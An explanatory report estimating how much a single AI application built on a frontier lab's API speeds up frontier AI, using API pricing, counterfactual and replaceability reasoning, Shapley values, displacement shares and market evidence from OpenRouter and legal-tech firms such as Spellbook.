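# How much one AI application speeds up frontier AI: counterfactual and replaceability estimates

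## AI applications, the labs that supply them, and the question of speed

Many companies sell software that depends on AI models they did not make. They pay the makers to use those models, and the makers spend part of what they earn on training stronger ones. A single company's product may therefore cause stronger models to arrive sooner. People mostly ask how much sooner when they are deciding whether to found, join or fund such a company and are uneasy about how fast AI is moving.

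A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given time, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in late 2026. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains frontier models and sells access to them; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best-known. A lab trains a model by running an enormous computation over text, images and other data to set the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Running the trained model to answer a request is a separate and much smaller computation, called *inference*.

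Labs sell access to their models mainly through subscriptions to their own chatbots and tools and through an *API*, the paid interface that other companies' software uses to send work to a lab's model. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic earns its revenue from metered usage and subscriptions. An *application* here is a product built on models that another company trained.

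Software people sometimes call such products "wrappers", because the first ones did little more than wrap a screen and some instructions around someone else's model. The description is less accurate now. Drew Breunig, quoted in Willison (2025), describes teams of domain experts who hire a programmer or two to write the code but supply the prompts (the written instructions to the model), labelled data and tests themselves. On this account, the builder adds knowledge of the field, while the lab still supplies the general ability to read, see and reason.

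### One payment, from user to lab

Suppose a user pays $10 a month for a phone app that estimates the calories in a meal from a photograph. The app store keeps a commission and passes the rest to the company that makes the app.

The user photographs lunch. The company's server adds its standing instructions (identify the foods, estimate the portions, return a total) and sends the picture and text through the lab's API. The lab's computers convert both into *tokens*, the small units that models process; a token of English text is roughly four characters, or three quarters of a word. The model produces its answer, also in tokens, and the app displays it as a number next to the photograph. The lab counts the input and output tokens and adds the charges to the company's monthly bill.

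According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If each meal takes 2,000 tokens in and 300 out (invented but plausible numbers), then

cost per meal = (2,000 × $8 + 300 × $40) / 1,000,000 = $0.028.

For a user who photographs three meals a day for thirty days, the company pays the lab $2.52, about a quarter of the subscription. The rest goes to the commission, wages, advertising and any profit.

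The company can change that sum a great deal without the user noticing. Labs sell weaker models alongside their best ones, and the rates in Anthropic's *Pricing* give the following bills for the same ninety meals, if the token counts stay the same:

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost per user per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $2.52 |
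| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1 | $5 | about $0.32 |

Anthropic itself recommends the Haiku models for simple tasks. It also halves the price for work that can wait, and charges much less for text that an application sends repeatedly, such as standing instructions. The company could also switch to an *open-weight model*, one whose parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. It would then pay only for computers, and the frontier lab would get nothing. So we can't tell much about what a lab earns from an application by counting its users. We also need to know which model the application calls, how often, and how much text each call involves.

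The type of work also affects the size of the bill. An Anthropic example prices a one-hour coding session on an older model, Claude Opus 5, at about 70 cents, as much as 25 photographed meals at the Fable 5.2 price. So coding tools can run up large bills with comparatively few users.

Even a small inference bill can affect how a small app charges its users. *How I Built the Perfect Calorie Tracker* explains that the calorie tracker Calculorie is free until a person uses it heavily, because inference "unfortunately doesn’t pay for itself". Its builder found that estimating calories accurately was the easy part and getting people to change how they eat was hard. A stronger model would not obviously help people change how they eat.

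Many builders buy access to a lab's models through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google, which resells the models and keeps a share of the payment. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount of these sales as revenue and books the cloud company's share as an expense. The lab may therefore keep less than a dollar of each dollar of revenue it reports, even before it pays its own costs.

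### The size of the business in late 2026

Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so outsiders can now see more of its accounts than they could a year ago. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Herrera and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, report that roughly 80% of what it took in during the first half of the year came from business customers paying by usage.

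That 80% includes both a bank whose staff use Claude to write internal software and a start-up that resells Claude's work to the public inside a product. Application builders account for only part of it, so the figure is best read as an upper bound on their share.

The customers also differ widely in size. About 250 of them each brought Anthropic more than $10 million over twelve months (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The imaginary calorie counter, with 10,000 subscribers and the most expensive model in the table, would pay about $300,000 a year, or roughly 1/225,000 of the lab's annualized third-quarter revenue. With the cheapest model, it would pay less than $40,000. An argument that works for a company of this size may well fail for one of the 250.

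### Why the answer is a length of time

*Frontier acceleration* is the time by which a given level of AI capability arrives earlier than it otherwise would. To state it exactly, fix some level of capability, for instance the ability to finish a month-long engineering project without help. Let T₁ be the date on which a model first reaches that level in the world where the application exists, and T₀ the date on which a model would have reached it had nobody founded the company. Then

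frontier acceleration = T₀ − T₁.

If the frontier reaches a given point on 10 June with the application and would have reached it on 11 June without it, the application has accelerated the frontier by one day. Nobody can observe the date without the application, T₀, so the acceleration has to be estimated.

Under this definition, the acceleration can be negative. A company that hired away a lab's best engineers and paid the lab little might delay the frontier. The acceleration also depends on the chosen level of capability. A product that brings one milestone forward by a day may not bring every later one forward by as much, since a lab that gets money early may have less to raise later. An acceleration of one day means that a milestone arrives a day earlier, not that AI progress becomes permanently faster.

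This report measures speedup in time because people usually care about time more than dollars. A legislature needs months to write a law and a research team needs months to design a safety test, and if a capability arrives a week early, they have a week less. Dollar figures are easier to find, but a dollar buys a different amount of progress in 2026 than it did in 2023.

Some people want this speedup to be small mainly because they think that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone do harm on a large scale, and that the work of preventing this is behind schedule. Anthropic, itself an AI lab, also warns that people could misuse a model as capable as Fable 5.2 for wide-reaching cyberattacks or dangerous bioweapons, and has put safeguards on Fable 5.2 for that reason. AI may also speed up its own development. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors, in the November amendment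 to its share filing, that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." If AI does speed up its own development, people who want time to prepare have more reason to protect the time that remains.

Others welcome acceleration. People who expect AI to find new medicines or make poor countries richer will see each day of delay as harmful, and the harm may be serious for patients who are ill now.

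Still others do not much mind faster AI progress, some because they think part of the work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend) cannot begin until AI is more capable. The forum discussion *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* gives an example: AI might need a humanlike grasp of other minds before researchers could study that ability and use it for alignment. Models have advanced a long way since then and the example may be out of date, but the reasoning applies to any safety problem that appears only in stronger systems. It supports indifference only up to a point, because someone who accepts it can still want plenty of time between the arrival of the stronger system and the one after it.

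A further reason for calm is that money may not be what holds AI back. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra summarises Arvind Narayanan's idea that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail in real conditions before they improve, which takes time, and that people may be reluctant to serve as guinea pigs. If that is right, an extra million dollars for a lab speeds up AI less than it seems to. But the same idea should also concern builders, because an application puts AI into real conditions and so could help it improve.

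None of these attitudes changes the estimated speedup. Two people can agree that a product brings the frontier forward by an hour and still disagree about whether that is harmful.

### Companies that advance AI and companies that use it

In March 2023, when Anthropic was just starting to sell its models, a writer on LessWrong complained that the phrase "AI company" no longer had a definite meaning. LessWrong is a web forum where people have long discussed the dangers of advanced AI. The writer said the phrase used to refer to a company that trained models to do things no AI had done before, but now also covered anyone who gave an existing model instructions in English. The writer's example was an app that counts calories from pictures of meals, and the writer found it odd to worry about how such an app affects the pace of AI.

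As a remedy, the writer proposed separating AI *capabilities companies*, which advance the state of the art, from AI *product companies*, which only use it. The writer then asked how much product companies increase AI capabilities, and whether it is unethical for someone who thinks AI will probably end in catastrophe to found such a company. The writer answered "I don't know" and listed arguments on each side.

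It is useful to distinguish companies that develop frontier models from those that build products on them. One reader replied that companies which only commercialise existing models do not meaningfully add to the danger. But a product company that does no frontier research may still help pay for it. The distinction also fits activities better than whole companies. Anthropic, for example, trains models and sells finished products to the public, so it competes with some of the builders who buy from it. A builder may also choose a product for the way it could steer the use of AI, as the nonprofit Ought did with its research assistant Elicit.

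The writer's first argument against founding a product company was that it would pay AI vendors, who would use the money to increase capabilities. The reply was that models would become a commodity. Many vendors would compete until none made much profit, open models would be good enough, and very little money would reach the companies at the frontier. More than three years later, this has only partly come true. Open-weight models exist and labs have been cutting prices, yet Nolan describes revenue that grew by nearly half in a single quarter despite the cuts. A lot of money does reach the frontier, but it is harder to establish how much of it any one builder is responsible for.

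### Money, expectations and people

Researchers try to trace an application's influence along three routes, of which money is the most direct. The application pays the lab, which spends some of the money on developing stronger models. To estimate this effect, researchers have to subtract what customers would have spent on the same lab's models through other products, and then the share of the remainder that the lab spends on things other than development.

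An application can add more to a lab's development budget by raising investors' expectations than by paying the lab directly. Labs spend money from investors, who supply it because they expect the market for AI to grow. A popular application is evidence that it will, and may persuade investors to give a lab more capital than they otherwise would have. A calorie counter with 10,000 users is very unlikely to have this effect, but a product that tens of millions of people take up in its first months might.

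The remaining way an application could affect the speed of frontier AI is through the people who build it. A founder and a team of engineers could have spent the same years at a frontier lab, on safety research, or on ordinary software. The LessWrong writer also imagined a chain in which one person takes the calorie-counting idea, the next builds a fitness coach instead, the one after that builds an automated manager, and eventually someone gives up on products and becomes a senior scientist at OpenAI. The writer doubted that this happens quickly, and thought it more likely that the rival builds a calorie counter anyway, loses after six months, and goes back to an ordinary programming job or into alignment research. But the writer noted that capabilities work pays better than alignment work and so attracts more of the people who have to make a second choice.

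An application may also speed up AI by generating usage data, by introducing techniques that labs copy, or by helping AI researchers with their own work. Estimates usually omit all three effects.

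## What a counterfactual estimate compares

To estimate T₀, the date of a milestone in a world where nobody founded the company, a researcher has to decide what happens instead. The users might move to a rival product or give up counting calories, and the founders might start another company. These assumptions can change the size of the estimated effect and even its sign.

An application's *counterfactual contribution* is

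V(world with the application) − V(comparison world),

where V is the quantity of interest, such as the dollars that frontier labs receive. The two worlds share the same history up to the founders' decision. After that they differ in everything that follows from the decision, including how rivals, customers and investors respond.

Take the imaginary calorie counter that pays a lab $300,000 a year. Suppose that if it did not exist, its users would turn to other AI products, and frontier labs would get $180,000 a year from them that way. Suppose also that the founders' second-best idea is a coding tool that would bring the labs $200,000 a year of new money. With these invented figures, the application's contribution to the labs' revenue is:

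| Comparison world | Labs receive, per year | Contribution of the application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody founds the company | $180,000 | +$120,000 a year |
| The company launches a year later | $180,000 in the first year, then $300,000 | +$120,000, once |
| The founders build the coding tool | $380,000 | −$80,000 a year |
| The company uses an open-weight model | $0 | +$300,000 a year |

The last row has the largest figure because an application that runs on an open-weight model still keeps its users away from rivals that pay the labs. The labs get nothing from those users, $180,000 a year less than if the company had never existed. For a founder who worries about acceleration, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the choice to start the company, provided that the users don't leave when the model changes.

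The right comparison depends on who is deciding what. A founder should compare the company with whatever they would do otherwise, which is often the third row. An engineer choosing a model for an existing product needs the fourth row. For an investor whose money someone else would have supplied a few months later, the second row is closer. The displacement share, d, applies to the first row and is 180,000/300,000, or 0.6.

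### How much of the gap others fill

Writers on career choice worked on this problem about a decade before the LessWrong writer asked about calorie counters. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2014) imagines a graduate, Sophie, who would save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned the job down, someone slightly less able would take it and save nine. By taking the job, Sophie would therefore save one more life a week than would be saved without her.

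MacAskill then applies the reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie refuses a job as a petrochemical engineer, someone else takes it and the company emits just as much carbon dioxide. She might as well take the job and give away most of the salary, and she might even emit less than her replacement would. A builder who thinks "someone else would have made this app" applies the same argument to a company.

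The strength of the argument depends on how much of the benefit the replacement would produce. In MacAskill's example, the replacement does nine tenths of Sophie's work, but in MacAskill's later estimate, described as conservative, only half of the benefit would happen anyway. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, added that the replacement gives up some other job, a third person fills that one, and so on down a chain. Comparing Sophie with her replacement covers only the first link. The rival who would have built the calorie counter would also have given something up to build it.

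Basic economics explains why others usually fill only part of a gap. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers, asked in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) how many extra jobs exist in a field once one more person joins it. The newcomer pushes the wage down very slightly. At the lower wage employers create some jobs, and some other workers leave for other fields. If employers add h jobs for each dollar that the wage falls, and l workers leave, then

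extra jobs = h / (h + l).

When h and l are equal, adding one worker adds half a job. If a regulator fixes the number of places, as with medical training in Britain, h is zero and a new worker only displaces someone else. These figures are averages, since one person rarely changes wages noticeably.

Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* describes the opposite extreme. Some firms hire everyone who is good enough, so each person who joins makes the firm larger instead of taking someone else's place. A commenter signing as Paul replies that such a firm still has a hiring standard and will tend to raise it as the field gets crowded, which moves the estimate back towards the middle. In the same comments, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours puts the usual range at 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs per added worker.

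A new application has a similar effect on its market. It takes some users from rivals, keeps some rivals from launching, and leads some people to count calories who otherwise would not have. But there is no reason to apply the range of 0.2 to 0.8 to apps. That range describes roughly interchangeable workers in a market with many employers, and a popular app may be much easier or much harder to copy than an engineer is to replace.

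There is good evidence that firms cannot perfectly replace employees. *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) studied about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly. The remaining workers' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, mostly among people in the same occupation as the dead colleague. This would not have happened if the firms could simply have hired an equivalent person. The researchers estimated from such effects that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. This evidence concerns people who already knew the firm and its work, so it is more relevant to closing an established company than to never starting one.

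80,000 Hours itself retreated in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The employer may find nobody suitable at the same salary, it argued, and the top candidate may be much better than the next. The person who loses out also goes on to do something else. Replaceability shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, without showing how much smaller, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. The article also apologises. In the early days, it admits, 80,000 Hours had sometimes suggested that a person's direct impact is typically near zero, and had used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. (Todd's comment under Kuhn's essay says that the organisation never claimed this.)

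A builder can start estimating d from the claim that "someone else would have done it," but that claim is not evidence that d is close to one.

### Contributions that add up to too much or too little

Counterfactual contributions may not add up to the total effect, even when each is estimated correctly. Suppose a lab and an application together bring a milestone forward by 12 hours. Neither would speed it up alone, because the application needs the lab's model and the lab earns nothing extra without the application. Each one's counterfactual contribution is therefore 12 − 0 = 12 hours, and the two sum to 24 hours, twice the actual speedup.

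Now suppose that two equally good calorie counters use the lab's models, and that either would attract all the users if the other did not exist. If one were removed, the milestone would still arrive 12 hours early. Each application's contribution is therefore 12 − 12 = 0 hours, even though removing both would delay the milestone by 12 hours.

*Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives examples of both problems. Two donors who each supply half the cost of a project worth 15 units are each credited with all 15. Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus independently, are each credited with none of it. In another example, ten people each publish a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first copy does all the damage. Any of them could correctly say that the other nine would have done it anyway.

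Sempere's remedy is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s. To calculate it, one adds the participants one at a time, records how much the total rises as each arrives, and averages each participant's results over every possible order of arrival. A single order can be badly misleading. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, describe two farmers moving a lump of hardened magma that is too heavy for one. The first farmer to arrive moves nothing and the second appears to move the whole lump, though the job needs both equally. Averaging over the two orders gives each farmer half the credit.

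For applications A and B and a lab L, there are six orders. Either application gains 12 hours once the lab is there, and the second adds nothing:

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | L adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, L | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, A, L | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| A, L, B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| B, L, A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| L, A, B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| L, B, A | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The averages sum to 12, as Shapley values always sum to the total. The lab gets two thirds because nothing happens without it, while each application has a substitute. Sempere finds the same split for an employer with two equally good applicants. With n interchangeable applications, the lab's share is n/(n + 1), because it adds the whole value in every order except those where it comes first. (Sempere gives 85.71% for seven applicants, but that is the share for six.) With ten applications, each application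 gets less than 1% of the total.

Competing applications are rarely perfect substitutes. If both applications together gain 16 hours instead of 12, removing either one reduces the gain by 4 hours, which is its counterfactual contribution. The Shapley values are 3⅓ hours for each application and 9⅓ for the lab. An application's Shapley value is therefore below its counterfactual contribution here, but it was above it when the applications were perfect substitutes, so no fixed discount converts one into the other.

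### What to do next, how to share the credit, and what a group should do

Sempere at first recommended using Shapley values to decide what to do. Suppose twenty people can each do a project worth 10 alone, or join one worth 100 that needs all of them. If they all join, each has a counterfactual contribution of 100 because the project needs everyone, so no one sees a reason to leave, and together they produce 100 instead of 200. Their Shapley values are 5 each for joining and 10 each for working alone, which correctly favor working alone.

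A standard reply uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, retold in the essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*. Four people can save a hundred lives, but only if all four take part. One of them could instead save fifty alone. Dividing the credit equally gives that person 25 lives for joining and 50 for leaving, although joining saves fifty more people. Sempere (2020) points out in *Shapley Values II* that the case refutes equal division but not the Shapley value, because a full Shapley calculation includes what the person could have done alone. That calculation gives the person 62.5 lives for joining and 50 for leaving.

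The philosopher Toby Ord raised a more damaging objection in a comment that Sempere reproduces. Suppose one donor has already paid half the cost of the project worth 15, and a second donor can either complete it or fund something else worth 10. Half the credit for the first project is 7.5, so a simple use of Shapley values favours the second project, and the world ends up 5 units worse off. Ord suggests treating settled decisions as background and applying the Shapley value only to decisions that are still open. Sempere answers that this invites manipulation, since donors could commit early to a favourite cause to attract other people's money. That worry is fair for donors who watch one another, but it hardly applies to a founder whose rivals launched their calorie counters last year for their own reasons.

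A founder deciding what to do next should use the counterfactual contribution, based on a realistic forecast of how others will react. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing responsibility for something that has already happened. If several builders agreed to fund safety research in proportion to their part in speeding up AI, two identical companies might owe nothing under counterfactual contributions but would owe equal amounts under Shapley values.

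Even for that purpose, the Shapley value is limited because it depends on who counts as a separate participant, as Sempere acknowledges. Adding an indispensable chipmaker to the example with two applications and 12 hours reduces each application's share from 2 hours to 1, though nothing about the applications has changed. Côté and Steuwer accept the method in principle but doubt that anyone has the information to use it on aid projects. Getting the information needed is at least as hard for AI applications, because a calculation for twenty applications and one lab needs an estimate for each of about two million possible combinations.

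A group that can act together has the simpler option of comparing its joint plans directly. The forum essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* defends Shapley values with the example of three teams developing vaccines, and a reader's reply shows how they can go wrong. Suppose success is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has an even chance of working. Making one or two attempts yields an average of 2 after costs, while making three yields only 1. With three teams, each has a Shapley value of ⅓. Because that is positive, all three go ahead, and the group gets the worst of those results. Another reader objected that a positive value only shows that taking part beats doing nothing, which is true. But teams with the same goal could talk and agree that one should stay out.

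Each of a hundred founders of AI applications may be right that the other ninety-nine would fill the gap if that founder quit, yet together the hundred may still send the labs a great deal of money. A funder deciding whether to back all hundred has to compare a world with all of them to a world with none, using a displacement share for the whole group. Adding up the founders' individual estimates would underestimate their combined effect.

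### From a yearly bill to a gain in time

For a single builder, the counterfactual contribution can be worked out in two steps. The first gives the application's addition to research spending, as a share of what all frontier labs spend:

x = R(1 − d)(p + a) / S.

R is the application's yearly API spending, and S is total yearly spending on frontier research. R(1 − d) is the money that labs would not otherwise have received. Pass-through, p, is the part of each such dollar that a lab spends on developing stronger models. Investor amplification, a, is the additional investor-funded spending that each such dollar brings about. Because 1 − d multiplies both p and a, the formula treats investors as responding only to new revenue. That may be wrong for a famous product, which can excite investors even if most of its customers came from elsewhere.

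The second step turns the share into time:

time gained ≈ e · ln(1 + x) / ln G years.

G is the factor by which S grows each year. If spending doubles every year, G is 2, and a permanent doubling of spending (x = 1) would bring every later level of spending forward by one year. The logarithms give the time gained from smaller additions. The effectiveness of extra money, e, is 1 if an added dollar buys as much progress as an existing one, and lower if labs are short of something money can't quickly buy, such as experienced researchers.

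Suppose the calorie counter has R = $300,000 and d = 0.6, and take round placeholder values for the rest: p = a = 0.5, S = $100 billion, G = 2 and e = 1. Then

x = 300,000 × 0.4 × 1 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.0000012,

and the time gained is about 0.0000017 years, or 55 seconds. For additions this small the result is almost exactly proportional to R, so a company with a bill a hundred times larger would gain about an hour and a half on the same assumptions.

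The formula assumes that x stays constant. Because S doubles every year, the application's contribution must double too. If the bill stays at $300,000, the same calculation gives 27 seconds a year later and 14 the year after. The gain also takes time to build up, because a model depends on research from earlier years, when the application may not have existed. The 55-second estimate is therefore too high for a company that opens and closes within a year.

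## How much of an application's demand is new

To estimate the displacement share, d, a builder has to work out where each customer would go without the application and which AI developer would be paid for the model used there.

Suppose that without the calorie counter its 10,000 subscribers, for each of whom it pays a lab about $30 a year, would spread out like this:

| Where the users would go | Users | Frontier labs receive per user, per year | Total |
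| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival app using the same lab's model | 2,400 | $30 | $72,000 |
| Rival app using another frontier lab's model | 1,500 | $24 | $36,000 |
| Rival app using an open-weight model | 1,100 | $0 | $0 |
| A frontier lab's own chatbot | 3,000 | $24 | $72,000 |
| No AI product | 2,000 | $0 | $0 |
| All users | 10,000 | | $180,000 |

The total of $180,000 gives the d of 0.6 assumed earlier. The $24 in the chatbot row assumes that one user in ten buys a new subscription at $20 a month and the others use a free version or a subscription they already have.

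The result depends heavily on that assumption. If none of the 3,000 buys a subscription, d falls to 0.36. If three in ten do, the labs collect $324,000, more than the application pays them, and d is 1.08. When d is above one, the application lowers the labs' revenue, because people who would have bought directly from a lab are buying from a company that passes on only part of their money.

This could well happen with coding tools. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, Anthropic's own tool, Claude Code, has overtaken both the code editor Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot in revenue. A programmer who gave up Cursor might switch to Claude Code, and Anthropic would then get the whole subscription instead of the part that Cursor spends on Claude.

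The *diversion ratio* is the fraction of customers leaving one product who switch to a particular rival. Here it is 50% for rival apps combined and 30% for the labs' chatbots, while the other 20% of users leave the market. Economists call the sales a product takes from other sellers *business stealing*, and the sales nobody would otherwise have made *market expansion*. Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston showed in 1986 that business stealing can draw too many firms into a market. Each new firm counts the sales it takes from others as a gain, although society gains little from them and bears the cost of setting up another firm. A builder who treats the whole API bill as a contribution to AI progress makes a similar mistake.

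Business stealing differs slightly from displacement, because customers taken from other AI products can still bring the labs new money. The calorie counter brings the labs $120,000 of new money. Half of it, $60,000, comes from people who would otherwise use no AI. Another $33,000 comes from people who would otherwise use apps that run on open-weight models, and the remaining $27,000 comes from people whose alternative would pay the labs a little less.

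### What model launches show about switching

The best public evidence on switching is about models rather than the applications built on them. It comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one API. Switching there takes little effort and the site publishes each model's daily use, so economists can see how use of existing models changes when a new one arrives.

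*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examines how model use changed after three launches in early 2025. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell as use of the new model rose, while use of competing models did not obviously change. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast, overtook every model in its comparison group without a matching drop in use of any of them. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly with no visible drop in use of the others, although developers could at first get only a free version with usage limits. Fradkin concludes that the Claude launch mainly replaced an older Claude, and that the Gemini launches expanded the market.

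The evidence for market expansion is weaker than it looks. Total daily use of OpenRouter grew from around 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion in the three months of the study. In a market growing that fast, a new model can take customers from a rival without reducing the rival's use, because the rival still grows, but more slowly than it would have. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, followed the marketplace through the rest of the year. They also think Gemini 2.0 Flash expanded the market, but they found that launches rarely moved total use away from its trend. The exception was Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap coding model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

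Neither study can show where an application's users would go without it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, coding assistants such as Cline could switch to it from the older model without losing any users. The data would show the same switch whether those users were loyal to Cline or about to leave it.

The studies are more useful for estimating which model a rival application would pay for. Fradkin found that people using Cline and its competitor Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. Demirer and colleagues also had records for individual firms from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. More than half of those firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest gave one model over 90% of their work. These findings are compatible because an application can serve many customers who each favour one model. A builder filling in the table should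 therefore look up which models the rivals use rather than assume an even split.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a thesis, estimated how readily OpenRouter's customers switch when prices change. The price of an individual model rarely changes, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and followed them for 27 weeks up to February 2026. Lisk divided the products into open-weight and proprietary groups and used a *nested logit*, a statistical model of choice in which products in the same group can be closer substitutes than products in different groups.

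If one product's price rises by 10%, Lisk's estimates imply that use of another product in the same group rises by about 1.3%, and use of a product in the other group by less than 0.1%. The first effect is about 15 times the second, although the data are consistent with a ratio anywhere from about 10 to 49. So a builder who leaves one proprietary model will probably choose another. This tends to raise d, since most of the money stays with companies that train proprietary models.

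Lisk could not observe people who leave the marketplace, so he had to assume how many potential customers are outside it. The main estimate assumes that the whole market is twice the use observed on OpenRouter. The nested-logit formula then implies that if a product with 15% of proprietary use lost customers, about 13% of them would leave the marketplace. If the market is instead assumed to be one and a half times observed use, this share falls to about 7%. The finding about open and proprietary models holds under both assumptions, but the share of customers who would leave the marketplace depends largely on the assumed market size.

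Open-weight models also receive a smaller share of spending than of tokens. Demirer and colleagues report that open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. The August figure conflicts with the statement in the paper's introduction that the share stayed below 30%. They also found that open-weight models were nearly 90% cheaper than proprietary models that do equally well on standard tests. If a quarter of all tokens go to models that cost a tenth as much, those models receive only about 3% of the spending. Most of that money goes to the companies that run the models.

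OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Programming accounts for nearly half of its recent use, and its customers are disproportionately start-ups. The data do not cover ChatGPT's own apps or, as Fradkin notes, Cursor. A person who stops using a calorie counter will mostly choose among phone apps and chatbots, and this research provides little evidence about that choice.

### When other buyers respond

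The calculation so far covers only the application's own users, but other buyers may respond too. New demand keeps the labs' computers busier, which makes prices higher than they would otherwise be, and some buyers then use less.

Economists measure these responses with *elasticities*. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which labs increase what they sell when the price rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, n, is the percentage by which buyers cut back. Suppose an application would increase demand by δ percent if prices stayed the same. The price then rises by some percentage P until supply and demand match again:

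sP = δ − nP, so P = δ / (s + n).

Quantity rises by sP. For small changes, revenue rises by the change in price plus the change in quantity:

- quantity rises by δs / (s + n)
- revenue rises by δ(1 + s) / (s + n).

With s = 1 and n = 1.1, quantity rises by only 0.48δ, because more than half of the extra use displaces use by other buyers. But the labs' revenue rises by 0.95δ, because the other buyers pay more for each unit and so spend almost as much as before. If n is exactly 1, they spend the same amount and revenue rises by the full δ.

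So it would be a mistake to use the quantity formula to argue that an application adds little to the labs' income. With n at 1.1, the revenue gain lies between 0.91δ, if labs cannot increase supply at all, and δ, if they can increase it without limit at the same price. The value of n matters more:

| Demand elasticity, n (with s = 1) | Rise in quantity | Rise in revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.67δ | 1.33δ |
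| 1.0 | 0.50δ | 1.00δ |
| 1.1 | 0.48δ | 0.95δ |
| 2.0 | 0.33δ | 0.67δ |

For the calorie counter, δ is the $120,000 of demand that its users would not otherwise have brought. Multiplying it by 0.95 leaves about $114,000, which raises d from 0.60 to 0.62. Mistakes about where the users would go without the app could easily change d by much more.

The value of 1.1 comes from Demirer and colleagues, who compared companies running the same open-weight model at different prices. Comparing them day by day, the researchers found that a 1% lower price went with about 1.11% more use. Some of that extra use came from customers of another company running the same model, so the researchers expect the whole market's elasticity to be a good deal smaller. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to the cheaper company automatically. Lisk's estimate for broader products is 0.78, or 1.10 with the smaller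 assumed market.

More recent evidence also points to a short-run elasticity of around one or less. SnipVote's *Ramp data shows AI spending stalling just as Anthropic nears its IPO* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch article based on customer data from Ramp, which tracks business spending. OpenAI and Anthropic had cut API prices roughly in half and token use was rising, yet spending grew by only 1.5% across August and September. If demand would have grown even without the cuts, n was below one. But PYMNTS's *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that some customers were replacing Anthropic's most powerful model with cheaper alternatives at the same time, so two months of spending cannot isolate the effect of price.

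Over several years n could be larger, because firms need time to find uses for cheaper AI. In the very short run, the price may not change. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, proprietary models changed price in fewer than 1% of weeks. A lab with spare computers can serve a new application without affecting anyone else, while a lab without them may limit each customer's use. The formula is better suited to a period of a year or two, when labs can set new prices and add computers.

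### Spellbook and the move from one lab to another

Spellbook sells an AI tool that reviews and drafts contracts in Microsoft Word, and it has used models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. SiliconANGLE (2025) described the product as powered by OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic's *Spellbook runs 530,000 contract reviews a month with Claude* reports that the company now runs mostly Claude models and has 5,000 customers.

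Anthropic has since become Spellbook's competitor as well as its supplier. LawSites' *Ironclad Founder Jason Boehmig Joins OpenAI* (2026) dates Anthropic's main move into the legal market to about May 2026, when it released 12 legal plugins and more than 20 connections to software that lawyers use. Spellbook could move its spending to OpenAI, but it would still be paying a competitor, because OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) announced a legal offering in September. The switch would not change Spellbook's d, because the labs as a group would receive the same amount.

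The new competition does change d, because it changes where Spellbook's customers could go. When the product launched in 2022, a lawyer without it would probably have read the contract by hand, and the labs would have received nothing. By October 2026, Ambrogi (2026), in *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*, counted Microsoft as the fourth AI giant in five months to build products for lawyers. Many of Spellbook's customers now have an alternative that would also bring revenue to a frontier lab, so Spellbook's d has probably risen a lot, even for customers who use the product as they did before.

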